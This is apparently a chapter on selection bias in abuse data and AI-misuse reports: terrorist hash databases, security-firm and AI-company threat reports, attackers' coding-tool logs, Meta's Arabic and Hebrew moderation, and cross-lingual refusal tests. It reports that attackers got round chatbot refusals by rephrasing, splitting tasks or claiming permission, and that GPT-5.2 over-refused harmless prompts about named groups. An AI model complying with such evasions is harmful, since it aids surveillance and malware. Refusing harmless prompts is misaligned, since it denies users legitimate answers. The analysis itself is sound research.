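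In its early years, GIFCT limited the database to material from groups and individuals on the United Nations Security Council's consolidated sanctions list. This gave competing companies from several countries a common standard, so they did not have to agree on who counts as a terrorist. But the UN has no general list of terrorist organisations. The sanctions list's terrorism entries come mainly from measures against al-Qaeda, Islamic State and the Taliban, so violent propaganda from a white supremacist group had zero probability of inclusion, however much the group produced.

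In 2021 BSR, a consultancy that GIFCT commissioned to assess its effects on human rights, criticised its reliance on the UN list, which BSR found had tilted the database towards Islamist material. Such a tilt can give members less help in finding far-right propaganda. It can also put Muslims and Arabic speakers who post news footage or document war crimes at greater risk of having their uploads matched with known terrorist material.

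GIFCT had already made an exception in 2019, after a white supremacist livestreamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. Under its new procedure for such emergencies, members could share hashes of an attacker's footage whether or not the attacker was on the UN list. The organisation's 2020 transparency report shows how much difference this made:

| Label | Share of the database |
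|---|---|
| Glorification of terrorist acts | 72% |
| Graphic violence against defenceless people | 16.9% |
| Radicalisation, recruitment and instruction | 2.1% |
| Imminent credible threat | 0.1% |
| Footage of the Christchurch attack | 6.8% |
| Footage of the attack in Halle, Germany | 2% |
| Footage of the attack in Glendale, Arizona | 0.1% |

Three attacks together accounted for 8.9% of the database, and the other 91.1% fell under the categories for listed groups. The far-right material is also less varied than the share for Christchurch suggests. People kept editing the video to get it past filters, and Facebook alone found more than 800 visually distinct versions, each of which could need its own hash. A large number of records can come from a single source, as with the racist tweets in one of the early datasets.

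The table can't show how large the bias was, because it breaks the material down by type rather than by ideology or language, and nobody knows what share of all terrorist material online is Islamist. Islamic State distributed huge amounts of propaganda in many languages, so even a representative sample from those years might have contained a lot of it. The rule is stronger evidence of bias, because it excluded whole movements regardless of what they posted.

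In July 2021 GIFCT announced that it would extend the database to attackers' manifestos, publications carrying a terrorist group's branding, and web addresses that the monitoring organisation Tech Against Terrorism had linked to terrorist content. Including manifestos made it possible to add far-right texts by authors who were not on any UN list. But a manifesto qualifies only after its author has attacked someone, so similar texts that have not been followed by an attack cannot be added on this basis.

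## Threat reports from security firms and AI companies

Alice keeps its archive private, but many security firms publish free reports on attacks they have investigated. Researchers can therefore count what the reports cover and compare it with other records. AI companies now publish similar reports about their own users and use the same cases to improve their safeguards.

### Attacks on activists and journalists

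Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay (2020), in *A tale of two cybers*, collected 700 public reports from 2009 to 2018 on targeted hacking and spying. Security firms wrote 629 of them and independent research centres wrote the other 71. Of the 629 commercial reports, 82 (13%) mentioned attacks on civil society, which includes activists, journalists and non-profit groups. These attacks were the main subject of 22 reports, a secondary subject of 30 and a passing mention in the other 30.

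The firms' reports almost never covered commercial spyware, which specialist companies sell to governments for breaking into phones. Eight tracked its use against particular targets, and two mentioned civil society. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, detected spyware infrastructure in 12 countries in 2012 and 51 in 2018, and tracked the spyware's use against civil society in 22 of them.

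Low counts don't establish bias by themselves, because nobody knows what share of targeted attacks hit civil society. If the true share were 5%, the firms would have covered these attacks more than their share warranted. Reports on a single group of attackers partly avoid this problem. The firms wrote 57 reports on APT28, a hacking group that US prosecutors have tied to Russian military intelligence. Civil society made up 21% of the targets in one of its campaigns, according to Citizen Lab, and 36% in another, according to the security firm SecureWorks. If all its campaigns had looked like these, any thorough report on the group would have mentioned civil society, but only 15 of the 57 did. Some of the others may have covered campaigns aimed only at armies and ministries. Even so, someone who read only the commercial reports would think that APT28 rarely targeted journalists.

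The gaps were also geographical. The firms reported attacks on civil society in Africa and South America only three times, all in Egypt. The independent centres produced about a ninth as many reports but documented twelve cases in five African countries and six in four Latin American countries.

As a further check, the team obtained data from a helpline that the digital rights organisation Access Now runs for civil society. Between January 2016 and May 2018, its cases were spread across the world much more evenly than the firms' reports, and many came from poorer countries that the firms had not covered. The two sets of proportions can't be compared directly, because calls for help differ from published investigations and the helpline only records people who know it exists and notice that something is wrong. But the calls make it very unlikely that countries were missing from the firms' reports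 because nobody was attacking civil society there.

The biggest contrast was in who got the blame. When the firms named a state behind an attack on civil society, it was China, Russia or Iran in 35 cases out of 40. For the independent centres it was 6 out of 17, and the rest included Ethiopia, Mexico and Saudi Arabia. These figures allow a rough calculation. In each set, the odds that a case involves one of the three countries equal the true odds multiplied by the ratio of the two inclusion probabilities. If both sets come from the same population of attacks, dividing one set's odds by the other's cancels the true odds:

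$$\frac{35/5}{6/11} \approx 12.8$$

The firms favoured cases attributed to the three countries about 13 times as strongly as the independent centres did, though with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 50. The two sets can't both be representative, but the calculation can't show which is closer to the truth. The firms, most of them North American, may over-represent America's rivals, or the centres may under-represent them, for instance because they study spyware vendors whose products China and Russia have less need to buy.

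### What firms watch and what they publish

Maschmeyer and colleagues describe selection in two stages. Firms watch only some attacks, and they publish only some of what they find. They earn their income by selling private reports to subscribers and protecting customers' networks, and the free reports advertise both. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, then a researcher at the security firm Kaspersky, called the intended result a "PR-coup".

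An attack makes a good advertisement if the method is new, the victim is important or the attacker is already famous. The team drew these criteria from public statements, earlier research and an interview with a researcher at one firm. Attacks on civil society usually don't meet the first two. Small charities can't afford premium security products, so they are unattractive customers, and their defences are often weak enough for cheap, familiar methods to work.

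Citizen Lab estimated that a campaign against Tibetan activists in 2016 and 2017 cost the attackers about $1,000. No security firm reported on it, even after Citizen Lab had. Six months later, the firm Recorded Future published a thorough report on another campaign against Tibetans and attributed it to the same attacker, whose methods had become more sophisticated by then. A dataset built from commercial reports would omit the earlier, cruder campaign.

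Outsiders usually cannot tell whether a firm never saw an attack or saw it and left it out of its report. Five commercial reports covered the hacking group Tropic Trooper and none mentioned civil society, although Citizen Lab had caught it attacking Tibetan groups. One of the five cited Citizen Lab's research on Tropic Trooper, and another listed a web address containing the word "tibetnews" among its technical traces, without comment. At least two firms therefore had some of the evidence and did not write about it, possibly because they thought it unimportant. This suggests that the omission happened at the publishing stage.

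Maschmeyer and colleagues present all this as consistent with their commercial explanation, not as proof of it. All three of their case studies came from investigations of attacks on civil society by Citizen Lab, which Deibert directs. Cases that one organisation counts as its own successes are a poor guide to how often others miss such attacks.

A security firm can fairly say that it reports what concerns its customers, since a collection full of attacks on banks suits a bank's security team. Maschmeyer and colleagues see the problem as one of omission and don't accuse the firms of discriminating against anyone. But the same collection, or a vendor's archive with the same gap, would be biased as training data for a public chatbot, because people who attack activists can use the chatbot too.

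### What AI companies report about their own users

An AI company sees the attacker's requests rather than the victim's network, so it can discover attacks on people who have never bought a security product. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes many such attacks. Most of its surveillance cases involve states spying on dissidents and minorities, including Uyghurs in Syria, Tibetan Buddhist organisations and Iranian exiles.

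The report describes operations that Anthropic stopped between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas of harm. The table below covers five of them. The other two are scams, such as a network of fake dating apps, and distillation, which is copying a model by training another on its answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic accused several Chinese companies, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, of distillation.

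OpenAI has recently published shorter reports that each cover one or two operations. The table includes *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) and *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October).

| Report and area | Origin (number of cases) | Languages or audiences | Tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, cyberattacks | Russia (1), China (1), no country named (4) | Russian, Chinese, French and Ukrainian speakers | Espionage, data theft, extortion, theft of access to AI |
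| Anthropic, influence | Russia (2), Iran, UAE, Turkey, France, Bangladesh, Kenya, Iranian exiles (1 each) | Persian, Arabic, Bengali, Spanish, English and others | Fake news sites, invented people, disguised state propaganda |
| Anthropic, surveillance | China (4), Iran (4), Mali (1), an Israeli-Singaporean firm (1) | Chinese, Persian, Arabic and others | Profiling dissidents, building monitoring software |
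| Anthropic, conventional weapons | China (3), Russia (2), Yemen (1) | Chinese, Russian, English | Weapons software, intelligence gathering, evading export controls |
| Anthropic, biology | Countries withheld (5) | – | Research on dangerous viruses and toxins |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | China (2) | Prompts in Chinese; output in English, Chinese, Italian and Japanese | Fake personas, mass comments, cartoons |
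| OpenAI, October 2026 | Russia (1), Iran (1) | Latin America (the Russian case) | A front research centre, fake journalists |

Even the language of a case can be ambiguous. The Chinese users in OpenAI's June report wrote their prompts in Chinese and often asked for English comments. In one of Anthropic's surveillance cases, a Chinese-speaking user who knew no Arabic had Claude write messages in Syrian dialect to recruit informants. A dataset sorted by prompt language would count the surveillance case as Chinese-language abuse, although its targets read Arabic.

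These cases influence what Claude does later. Anthropic feeds new tactics from its influence investigations back into its detection systems, and it recently launched classifiers for traffic about explosives and weapons development. In one of three cases linked to Chinese police and state security, Claude refused a request but complied when the user rephrased it, and in another it complied over many sessions. Anthropic says it is using those findings in new safeguards and model training. It has not published how much of its training data comes from such investigations.

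### Why the counts are not prevalence

The table lists 31 cases from Anthropic outside biology, and 18 of them (58%) trace back to China, Russia or Iran. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases and warns that they "aren't typical misuse", so the 58% should not be read as these countries' share of all misuse of Claude.

The mix of countries in OpenAI's threat reports depends heavily on which cases the company decides to write about. Both operations in its June report were Chinese. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described a Russian campaign built around a supposed Israeli think tank, and the company also banned accounts belonging to a scam operation in Cambodia, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. The October report covered Russia and Iran. China's share of the cases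 therefore fell from 100% to zero between June and October, but this drop does not measure what Chinese users were doing.

A report with more cases has the same problem. In OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), four of the ten cases probably came from China. Suppose that only 10% of all misuse did, but that OpenAI was six times as likely to find and publish a Chinese case as any other. The expected share of Chinese cases would then be

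$$\frac{0.1 \times 6}{0.1 \times 6 + 0.9 \times 1} = 40\%$$

The expected share would also be four cases in ten if 40% of misuse were Chinese and the company found and published all cases at the same rate. Readers can't tell from the report which of the two situations occurred.

A "case" also has no fixed size. Anthropic's Bangladeshi case involved one man with 29 accounts who produced fake news in batches. One of the Russian influence cases combined four people working for different state media outlets, and the Iranian one combined three propaganda institutions. One biology case involved a reseller whose dozen or more customers exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days.

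Some users are also easier to catch than others. Neither company allows access from China or Russia, and Anthropic blocks Iran as well. People in blocked countries have to hide their location, so they break a rule before they type anything harmful. Someone in Ohio who sent the same prompts would give investigators one less reason to look. Tracing the activity to its source then depends on users being careless. The Iranian propagandists used foreign phone numbers and software that hid their location, but they named their employers in conversation with Claude and uploaded or produced documents with official branding in the footers. A more careful group might have appeared in the report with no country identified, or not at all.

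Detection also depends partly on outside tips, which prompted two of the nine influence investigations. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that tracks Russian influence, alerted Anthropic to the operation in the Central African Republic, and OpenAI alerted it to the one in Kenya. Two cases are too few to show that Anthropic's own detection is weaker in Africa, but similar campaigns in countries that no watchdog follows would have been less likely to be found.

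Commercial interest is easiest to see in OpenAI's June report. One of the two campaigns blamed American data centres for high electricity prices. The other criticised US technology policy and had links to accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had been stolen. OpenAI put this activity in the lowest category on a six-step scale of how far a campaign spreads. It said the activity still deserved attention because the target, AI infrastructure, matters to America's technological lead, but that infrastructure also matters to OpenAI's business. Maschmeyer and colleagues found that security firms look for three things, including a famous adversary and a prominent victim. Still, self-interest doesn't explain everything that AI companies publish. Anthropic's report also exposes a French advertising agency, an operation for officials of the United Arab Emirates, and a small campaign in Kenya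 that reached almost nobody.

### Larger counts and lost sight

A company that counted every account it banned would not have to choose which cases to describe. Anthropic came closer to this when it analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, a set too large to consist only of remarkable cases. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reports that 67.3% of the accounts had used AI for offensive tooling, such as writing malware.

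That figure is still a share of the accounts Anthropic caught, and malware is probably easier to recognise than more ordinary-looking work. In one of Anthropic's Russian cases, a purchasing manager used Claude to get round export controls, and each of his requests for suppliers or price quotes looked mundane on its own. If the accounts that built offensive tools were twice as likely to be caught as the others, their true share would be about 51%. Anthropic has since updated its classifiers and expanded its other detectors to cover the high-risk behaviour the analysis found. This should catch more such users, but it risks the same feedback problem as active learning.

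A company also cannot see what people do after they leave its product. One platform that served virologists in countries where Anthropic offers no service used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a phone surveillance system for state intelligence, but the finished system runs on local models, so banning his account did not stop it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different points in an operation.

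A company sometimes sees little of an operation's harmful activity. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the Russian operators in OpenAI's October case mostly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to a superior, and that in most cases OpenAI did not see them making campaign material with it. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) adds that much of what their fake research centre published was genuine research by Latin American employees who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. The operators' chats could help investigators expose the operation, but many of them would look like office paperwork as training examples.

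### Prompt logs from attackers' machines

AI coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini can leave a log of the user's prompts on the user's own computer. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) describes what Talos, Cisco's security research arm, learned from a large collection of logs left on attackers' machines. The attackers wrote malicious software, expanded criminal operations and looked for security flaws, sometimes to claim the rewards that companies pay for reporting them.

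Safeguards gave little protection with any of the companies' tools. Attackers seldom needed sophisticated tricks and could usually just say they were allowed to do the work. One met resistance from a model, switched to an uncensored version and completed the task. Another was running denial-of-service attacks, and the tools already existed by the time a model objected. Results depended heavily on skill. Beginners could produce malware that worked to some extent but struggled to improve it, while experts built complex systems.

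The logs include requests that no detector flagged, and they can show the same person moving from one company's model to another's. An AI company's report is likely to miss both. Anthropic's report mentions an Iranian malware developer whose openly malicious requests Claude refused nine times out of ten. Claude did less well when he split the work into small tasks that looked harmless. The logs suggest that many attackers never make openly malicious requests, so the refusal rate alone would give a reader too favourable a view of the safeguards.

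The coding-tool logs come from people who made mistakes. An attacker who deletes the files or keeps the machine secure has little chance of appearing in the collection. The logs also miss some kinds of abuse, such as a fraudster writing romance-scam messages in a browser. Some people hunting for security flaws may be doing legitimate work, so which logs count as abuse depends partly on how they are labelled.

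The way researchers find these machines could also make safeguards look worse than they are. Suppose 100 people try to build malware with AI, and refusals persuade 60 to give up. If researchers find only machines used in attacks, they will see some of the 40 who succeeded and none of the 60 who stopped, so the safeguards will seem to have deterred nobody. Cisco also sells security products, so it has a commercial reason to publish evidence that AI companies' defences are failing, just as AI companies have a reason to publicise the operations they stopped. Matching the attackers in Talos's logs with the accounts AI companies have banned could give a rough capture-recapture estimate of how many attackers both missed.

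## User reports and Meta's moderation in Arabic and Hebrew

Most social media platforms let users report posts they think break the rules. Platforms use these reports to find abuse their automated systems have missed, and often to improve the training of those systems, as Quint, Theocharis and colleagues (2026) note in *Bystanders and Reporters*. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced in January 2025 that it would rely more on someone reporting less serious violations before it acted on them.

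### The steps of a user report

For a case of abuse to become a usable report, someone has to see it, recognise it as harmful, know how to report it and trust the platform enough to do so. A reviewer then has to understand it. As with infiltration, the inclusion probability is the product of the chances of passing each step. The figures below are invented and assume that two communities suffer equal amounts of abuse.

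| Step | Community A | Community B |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who might object sees the abuse | 80% | 80% |
| That person recognises it as harmful | 90% | 80% |
| They know how to report it | 80% | 50% |
| They trust the platform enough to report it | 50% | 30% |
| The reviewer understands it | 90% | 60% |
| All five steps | 26% | 6% |

Out of 1,000 cases in each community, the platform ends up with about 259 records from A and 58 from B, an 82-to-18 split.

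The gap shrinks when many people see the same post, because one report is enough. In this example, a person who sees the abuse has a 36% chance of reporting it in A and a 12% chance in B. If 20 people see a post and act independently, it is almost certain that at least one will report it in A, and the chance in B is $1 - 0.88^{20}$, or about 92%. Most of the remaining gap then comes from the reviewers. Reluctance to report therefore distorts the data most in private messages and small groups, where only one or two people could object. (Real viewers aren't independent, since each may assume that somebody else has already reported the post.)

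### What studies have measured

No study has measured all five steps for two communities, but several have measured one or two of the steps. Internet Matters' *Understanding & improving how children report online harm* (2025) surveyed 1,000 British children aged 9 to 17. Of those who had experienced harm online, 36% had ever reported it to the platform. The rate was 56% for scams, 38% for hate speech and 23% for false information. It was 55% for bullying by strangers but 31% for bullying by people the child knew, possibly because children feared that the bully would find out. Among Instagram users, 67% knew how to report something there. Four in ten of all the children surveyed thought that platforms ignored reports or took too long to respond.

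The Lisbon Council's *Children aged 11-17 Response to Exposure to Harmful Content* presents figures from the British regulator Ofcom showing that 12% of children who came across harmful content reported it and 47% ignored it or scrolled past. The 12% is the share of children who have ever reported something, so the share of incidents reported is probably much lower. But in a survey of undergraduates for the UCLA Initiative to Study Hate's *Where You Find Hate on Social Media*, 38% said they had reported the last hate speech they saw. Correcting a dataset for under-reporting would therefore give very different results depending on which survey was used.

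A language barrier can stop people from reporting abuse even when they are willing to. According to a leaked Facebook research note from January 2021, described by the American news station KVIA, the form for reporting hate speech in Afghanistan was still mostly in English for Pashto speakers, and even the Pashto translation of "hate speech" seemed to be wrong. Facebook had not translated its pages on hate speech and misinformation into Pashto or Dari either, according to MPR News' *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021).

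Reviewers may also misunderstand the post. Another leaked document showed that Facebook had used machine translation so that English-speaking reviewers could judge borderline posts in other languages. Lien and Vishwanath, in *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation*, showed four of these posts to 88 Mandarin speakers in Taiwan and Facebook's translations to 175 English speakers. Facebook had translated one post that meant "go die" as "Monkey". The two groups disagreed significantly about which posts broke the rules. The participants were ordinary users, not trained moderators, and people in different countries might have disagreed even with perfect translations.

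*A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (Human Rights Myanmar, 2026) tracked what happened to reports of hateful Facebook posts. Researchers found 232 such posts and waited a month, by which time 132 had disappeared. They then reported the other 100 from ordinary accounts. Facebook removed 3 of the posts, rejected the reports on 89 and never decided on the other 8. Appeals led to the removal of 13 more posts. Many of the rejections came exactly 96 or 120 hours after the report, so the researchers suspected that some reports had expired without anyone assessing them, but they couldn't confirm this.

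The 3% is not a typical success rate, because Facebook had already removed the posts it recognised most easily during the month's wait. The researchers also judged the posts by international human rights standards, which differ somewhat from Facebook's rules. If a platform treats a rejected report as proof that a post was harmless, a hateful post in Burmese may enter the training data labelled as harmless, which is worse than leaving it out.

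### Who reports, and about whom

*Social bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online* (Enock, Margetts and Bright, 2025) describes five experiments, each with just over 300 Americans. Participants read invented comments below a news story and flagged any they found offensive and would normally report. They flagged between 47% and 60% of the abusive comments. They were more likely to flag abuse of their own side in a political dispute than abuse of the other side, but only by 4 to 12 percentage points.

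In the climate change experiment, participants flagged 56.5% of the abuse against their own side and 48.6% of the abuse against the other. If only outsiders saw the abuse against a group, a gap of this size would reduce correct reports by about a seventh. A reporting form in the wrong language could reduce them much more.

Loyalty had a much bigger effect on how often people flagged harmless comments. The same participants flagged 4.6% of mild criticisms of their own side and 0.5% of those aimed at the other side. Suppose a platform carries 1,000 mild criticisms of a group and 10 abusive comments about it. At these rates, a member of the group who read them all would flag 46 criticisms and about 6 abusive comments, whereas an outsider would flag about 5 of each. About half of the outsider's flags would be correct, compared with only one in nine of the member's. Biased reporting may therefore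 damage the data more by adding harmless posts than by leaving out abuse, unless reviewers catch the mistakes.

People who report may also differ from other users. Quint and colleagues surveyed 699 people who had sent reports to REspect!, a German organisation that collects complaints about potentially illegal content. Their average age was 47, and 54% were men. They were politically well to the left of a comparison sample of the German population, and half had attended a protest in the past year. A few frequent reporters sent a disproportionate share of the reports.

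This group is unusual even among people who report. About 34% of Germans have reported something to a platform, but only around 5% have gone to an outside organisation, and no more than 11% of REspect!'s reporters answered the survey in any month. Their reports also cover abuse of people unlike themselves. In 39% of cases the content attacked a group the reporter did not belong to, and in 18% it attacked the reporter personally.

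### False and organised reports

Some people report posts to silence the people who wrote them. MPR News describes "electronic armies" that supported Syria's then president, Bashar al-Assad, and flagged dissidents' posts so Facebook would remove them. Israeli security agencies also sent Facebook thousands of orders to take down Palestinian posts and accounts. Ashraf Zeitoon, Facebook's head of policy for the region until 2017, said they "flood our system". A government's request isn't necessarily unfounded, but if a platform's data includes many such requests, posts the government watches are more likely to be included than equally harmful posts it ignores.

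Reporting services can also be attacked. After REspect! became Germany's first "trusted flagger" (an organisation whose reports platforms must prioritise under EU law), attackers targeted its portal and the link to a survey by Quint and colleagues, who discarded 156 inauthentic responses and kept 699. Because the discarded responses were survey answers rather than reports, they can't be used to estimate how common false reporting is.

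Some evidence suggests that most abuse reports are honest. *The Social World of Content Abusers in Community Question Answering* (2015) examined Yahoo Answers, a site where users answered each other's questions and human inspectors checked reports. Users who sent more reports also had more of them confirmed, and the researchers concluded that a reported post was very likely to have broken the rules. The correlation alone doesn't establish this, because it would be just as strong if half of everyone's reports were wrong. Few people also had a political reason to manipulate a question-and-answer site. Platforms don't systematically publish data on who reports what, so the share of organised false reports on a site such as Facebook is unknown.

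### BSR's review of May 2021

In May 2021, protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem led to clashes, Hamas rocket attacks on Israel and Israeli airstrikes on Gaza. Civil society groups complained that Meta was restricting Palestinian speech and leaving up antisemitic posts. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on disputed moderation decisions, called for an independent review. Meta commissioned the review from BSR, the consultancy that had also assessed GIFCT.

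BSR published its findings in September 2022. It concluded that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content, relative to the number of speakers of each language in Israel and Palestine. Meta more often left up posts that broke its rules when they were in Hebrew. Both errors occurred in both languages. Some Israelis lost posts that broke no rule, and some incitement against Israelis stayed online.

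BSR published no error rates because it considered Meta's data unsuitable for detailed disclosure, and it had no reliable measure of how many posts in either language broke the rules. These gaps limit what the per-speaker comparison can show. Suppose reviewers wrongly remove 5% of the posts they check in each language. If Meta's systems send them 2,000 posts from one community and 500 from an equally large one, they will wrongly remove 100 and 25. The first community is treated worse even though the reviewers are equally accurate in both languages. BSR found that Meta's systems flagged potentially violating posts at a much higher rate in Arabic than in Hebrew, which may explain part of the difference.

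Meta responded with a list of promises (Meta, 2022) and later reported on their status (Meta, 2023, 2024, 2025). The table compares Meta's changes with the main causes that BSR identified.

| Cause | Situation in May 2021 | Meta's changes |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | A classifier for hostile speech in Arabic, but no working one in Hebrew | Hebrew classifier running by September 2022 |
| Reviewers | Possible mismatch between reviewers and Arabic dialects; recent loss of Hebrew-speaking moderators | More Hebrew moderation after October 2023; routing of Arabic posts by dialect from November 2024 |
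| Banned organisations | Ban on praising listed groups, including Hamas, which governed Gaza | Narrower ban on "glorification", two tiers of groups and more room for political discussion |
| Blocked hashtags | Contractor blocked #AlAqsa | Approval of new keywords by Meta's own specialists |

Classifiers and reviewers could make each other's errors worse. BSR did not measure the Arabic classifiers' accuracy for the Palestinian dialect, but thought it was probably lower, partly because the classifiers had learned from the decisions of reviewers who may not have understood the dialect. If such a reviewer mistakes an ordinary Palestinian expression for a threat, the classifier can then send reviewers more posts with that expression. According to an internal Facebook document cited by Lien and Vishwanath, the algorithms for detecting Arabic terrorist content had an error rate of 77% in the Middle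 East and North Africa.

Meta's list of banned organisations would have had unequal effects even if reviewers had made no mistakes. Meta follows US law on foreign terrorist organisations, and BSR noted that legal lists around the world focus disproportionately on Muslim individuals and groups. The UN list used for GIFCT's database had a similar focus. Meta's rules made no exception for praising a listed group's work as a government, so Palestinians could break them in ordinary political discussion. Penalties were severe, and those imposed by mistake stayed in place unless the user appealed. Civil society groups told BSR that some violent Israeli extremist groups were missing from Meta's list.

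The #AlAqsa error also began with a list, this one from the US Treasury, which included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group. An employee of an outsourcing firm copied terms from it, and Facebook then hid the hashtag, which people were using for the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam.

BSR attributed none of this to user reports. The higher detection rate in Arabic was for posts that Meta's own systems had found, and such a gap can arise even if users in both languages report equally often. Suppose that each language has 1,000 posts that break the rules and that users report 10% of them. If Meta has a classifier that finds 60% of the remaining Arabic posts but has no Hebrew classifier, it ends up with 640 Arabic records and 100 Hebrew ones. Organised reporting may have added to the wrongful removals, but the review contains no figures on it.

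BSR found no evidence of intentional bias. In a joint statement published by Human Rights Watch (2022), rights groups welcomed the review but called Meta's censorship of Palestinians deliberate.

### What Meta left undone

By June 2025, Meta counted 16 of BSR's 21 recommendations as fully implemented, but it marks a recommendation "complete" even when it has only partly carried out what it promised. BSR had asked for more staff and resources to handle urgent reports from governments and from "trusted partners", the outside organisations that alert Meta to harmful content. Meta's final update describes clearer rules for these reports, better tools and faster responses, but no additional staff.

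Meta has not published error rates from before and after these changes, so outsiders can't tell how much the gap between Arabic and Hebrew has narrowed. In October 2024, a month before Meta began routing posts by dialect, a group of organisations still complained in ARTICLE 19's *Israel and Palestine* (2024) that Meta removed too much content about Palestine and did too little about hostile speech in Hebrew.

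Two of the unfinished recommendations would have made it easier to study selection bias. In 2022 Meta promised to publish how many reports it receives from governments about content that is legal but may break its rules. In December 2025 it was still working on the systems to count them. Meta also abandoned a plan to track how much hate targets each group, citing limited resources. BSR had suggested letting users tag hateful posts with the group under attack. The tag counts would have reflected who reports as well as who gets attacked, so Meta would also have needed a random sample of posts, labelled by people who knew the languages.

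### Why private misuse of a chatbot goes unreported

Most people who might object to abuse can't see it when it happens in a private conversation. Outside groups told BSR that right-wing Israelis had used WhatsApp, Meta's encrypted messaging service, to incite violence and coordinate attacks. Meta can't read encrypted messages unless a participant passes them on, and people who support an attack have no reason to do that. A chatbot conversation usually has only one human participant, so if that person is misusing the model, nobody else is there to report it. An AI company may be able to sample conversations directly, which Meta can't do on WhatsApp, but it can't count on users to report the worst ones.

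Victims can't fill the gap in user reports, because they don't know how the model was used. Someone who receives a phishing email, for example, doesn't see the conversation in which a model wrote it. They may complain to their bank or email provider without knowing that AI was involved, and even if they suspect it, they can't tell which company's model to report.

User reports should therefore over-represent answers that offend or hurt the user and largely miss misuse that gives the user what they want. Suppose a chatbot upsets 1,000 users and helps another 1,000 write phishing emails. If 5% of the upset users report the answer and one of the phishers does, perhaps by accident, the company receives 50 reports of upsetting answers and one of phishing. A dataset built from these reports would be 98% upsetting answers, although the two problems were equally common.

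Users are also likely to leave some harmful answers unreported because they welcome them at the time. A person who asks a chatbot for ways to hurt themselves and gets them may not complain, and a person whose delusions it encourages may not either. Relatives might report the conversation later if they find it.

Another problem with ratings is that a fraudster and an office manager who wants to open a locked filing cabinet have the same reason to give a thumbs-down when the model refuses and a thumbs-up when it complies. The company can't tell which refusal was correct until someone reads the conversations, and training the model simply to earn better ratings would push it towards helping both people.

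Research on social media indirectly supports this prediction. Teenagers interviewed for Internet Matters said they were more likely to report something that affected them, their friends or their family. The German reporters often acted for groups they did not belong to, but they could do so only because they could see the abuse. Some chatbot misuse does become visible, for instance when someone posts a fake image or a watchdog notices a propaganda campaign and alerts the company.

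An AI company could test the prediction by sorting its user reports and a random sample of conversations into the same categories of harm and comparing the two. It is unclear whether any company has published such a comparison, or even a count of user reports by type of harm, so the size of this bias in chatbot data is unknown.

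## Refusals across languages: GPT-5.2 in English and Swahili

Outsiders can't inspect the abuse data used to train a commercial chatbot, but they can send the chatbot the same request in two languages and compare the answers. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026) did this with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, using English and Swahili, a language with over 100 million speakers.

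### Harmless prompts about named groups

Each prompt was the start of a sentence, which the model had to finish in under 30 tokens (roughly 20 English words). The researchers wrote 50 neutral templates, such as one about what a member of a group is known for, and inserted the names of groups defined by race, religion, gender, age, disability, income, education, migration or nationality. This produced 4,900 English prompts, which implies 98 group names. They then used Google Translate to translate every prompt into Swahili.

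GPT-5.2 refused 169 of the English prompts (3.4%) and none of the Swahili ones. Gemini refused none in either language. Of GPT-5.2's refusals, 104 were for prompts about race or ethnicity.

The paper reports refusal rates of 17.8% for "Black person", 11.8% for "Asian person" and 8.9% for "Jewish person". These appear to be each group's share of all 169 refusals, because they match 30, 20 and 15 refusals. They can't be the shares of prompts about each group that GPT-5.2 refused, because with 50 templates those would be multiples of 2%. If every name went into every template once, GPT-5.2 refused 60% of the prompts about a Black person, 40% of those about an Asian person and 30% of those about a Jewish person.

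Since the prompts were harmless, each of these refusals was an over-refusal, and GPT-5.2 behaved better in Swahili than in English. Zhang and colleagues conclude that English words trigger the refusals, which fits their results. Their experiment can't establish their other conclusion, that speakers of languages with less training data get weaker protection, because none of the prompts was harmful. A model that answers every harmless Swahili prompt might still refuse every harmful one.

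Selection bias could produce this pattern if English abuse data contains many attacks on Black, Asian and Jewish people and few harmless sentences about them. OpenAI's moderation classifier once made a similar error when it flagged the phrase "black women." Only about 5% of that classifier's training samples were in languages other than English, so a model trained on similar data would have had little chance to learn the same error in Swahili. But OpenAI has not published GPT-5.2's safety data, so this explanation is a guess.

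Zhang and colleagues explain how they graded stereotypes and sentiment but not how they identified refusals, and a search for English refusal phrases would miss a refusal written in Swahili. Native speakers found systematic errors in the translations, including an invented word for "Sikh". Zhang and colleagues say that the refusal gap is independent of translation quality. That claim is too strong, because a model may not connect a mistranslated name with the group. Bad translation is still an unlikely reason for 30 refusals about a Black person in English and none in Swahili.

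The refusals affect another of the paper's findings. GPT-5.2's completions about race contained stereotypes 39.2% of the time in English and 51.2% in Swahili. The reported test statistics imply 600 prompts about race in each language. If the researchers counted the 104 English refusals as free of stereotypes, the rate among the English prompts that GPT-5.2 answered was about 47%. Most of the apparent increase in Swahili would then come from the refusals in English.

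### Harmful prompts in West African languages

Gemini 2.5 Flash, which made no mistakes on the harmless prompts, did much worse in a test with harmful ones. Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, sent it 14 harmful requests in each of five languages and estimated how often it refused:

| Language | Refusals |
|---|---|
| English | about 90% |
| Yoruba | about 55% |
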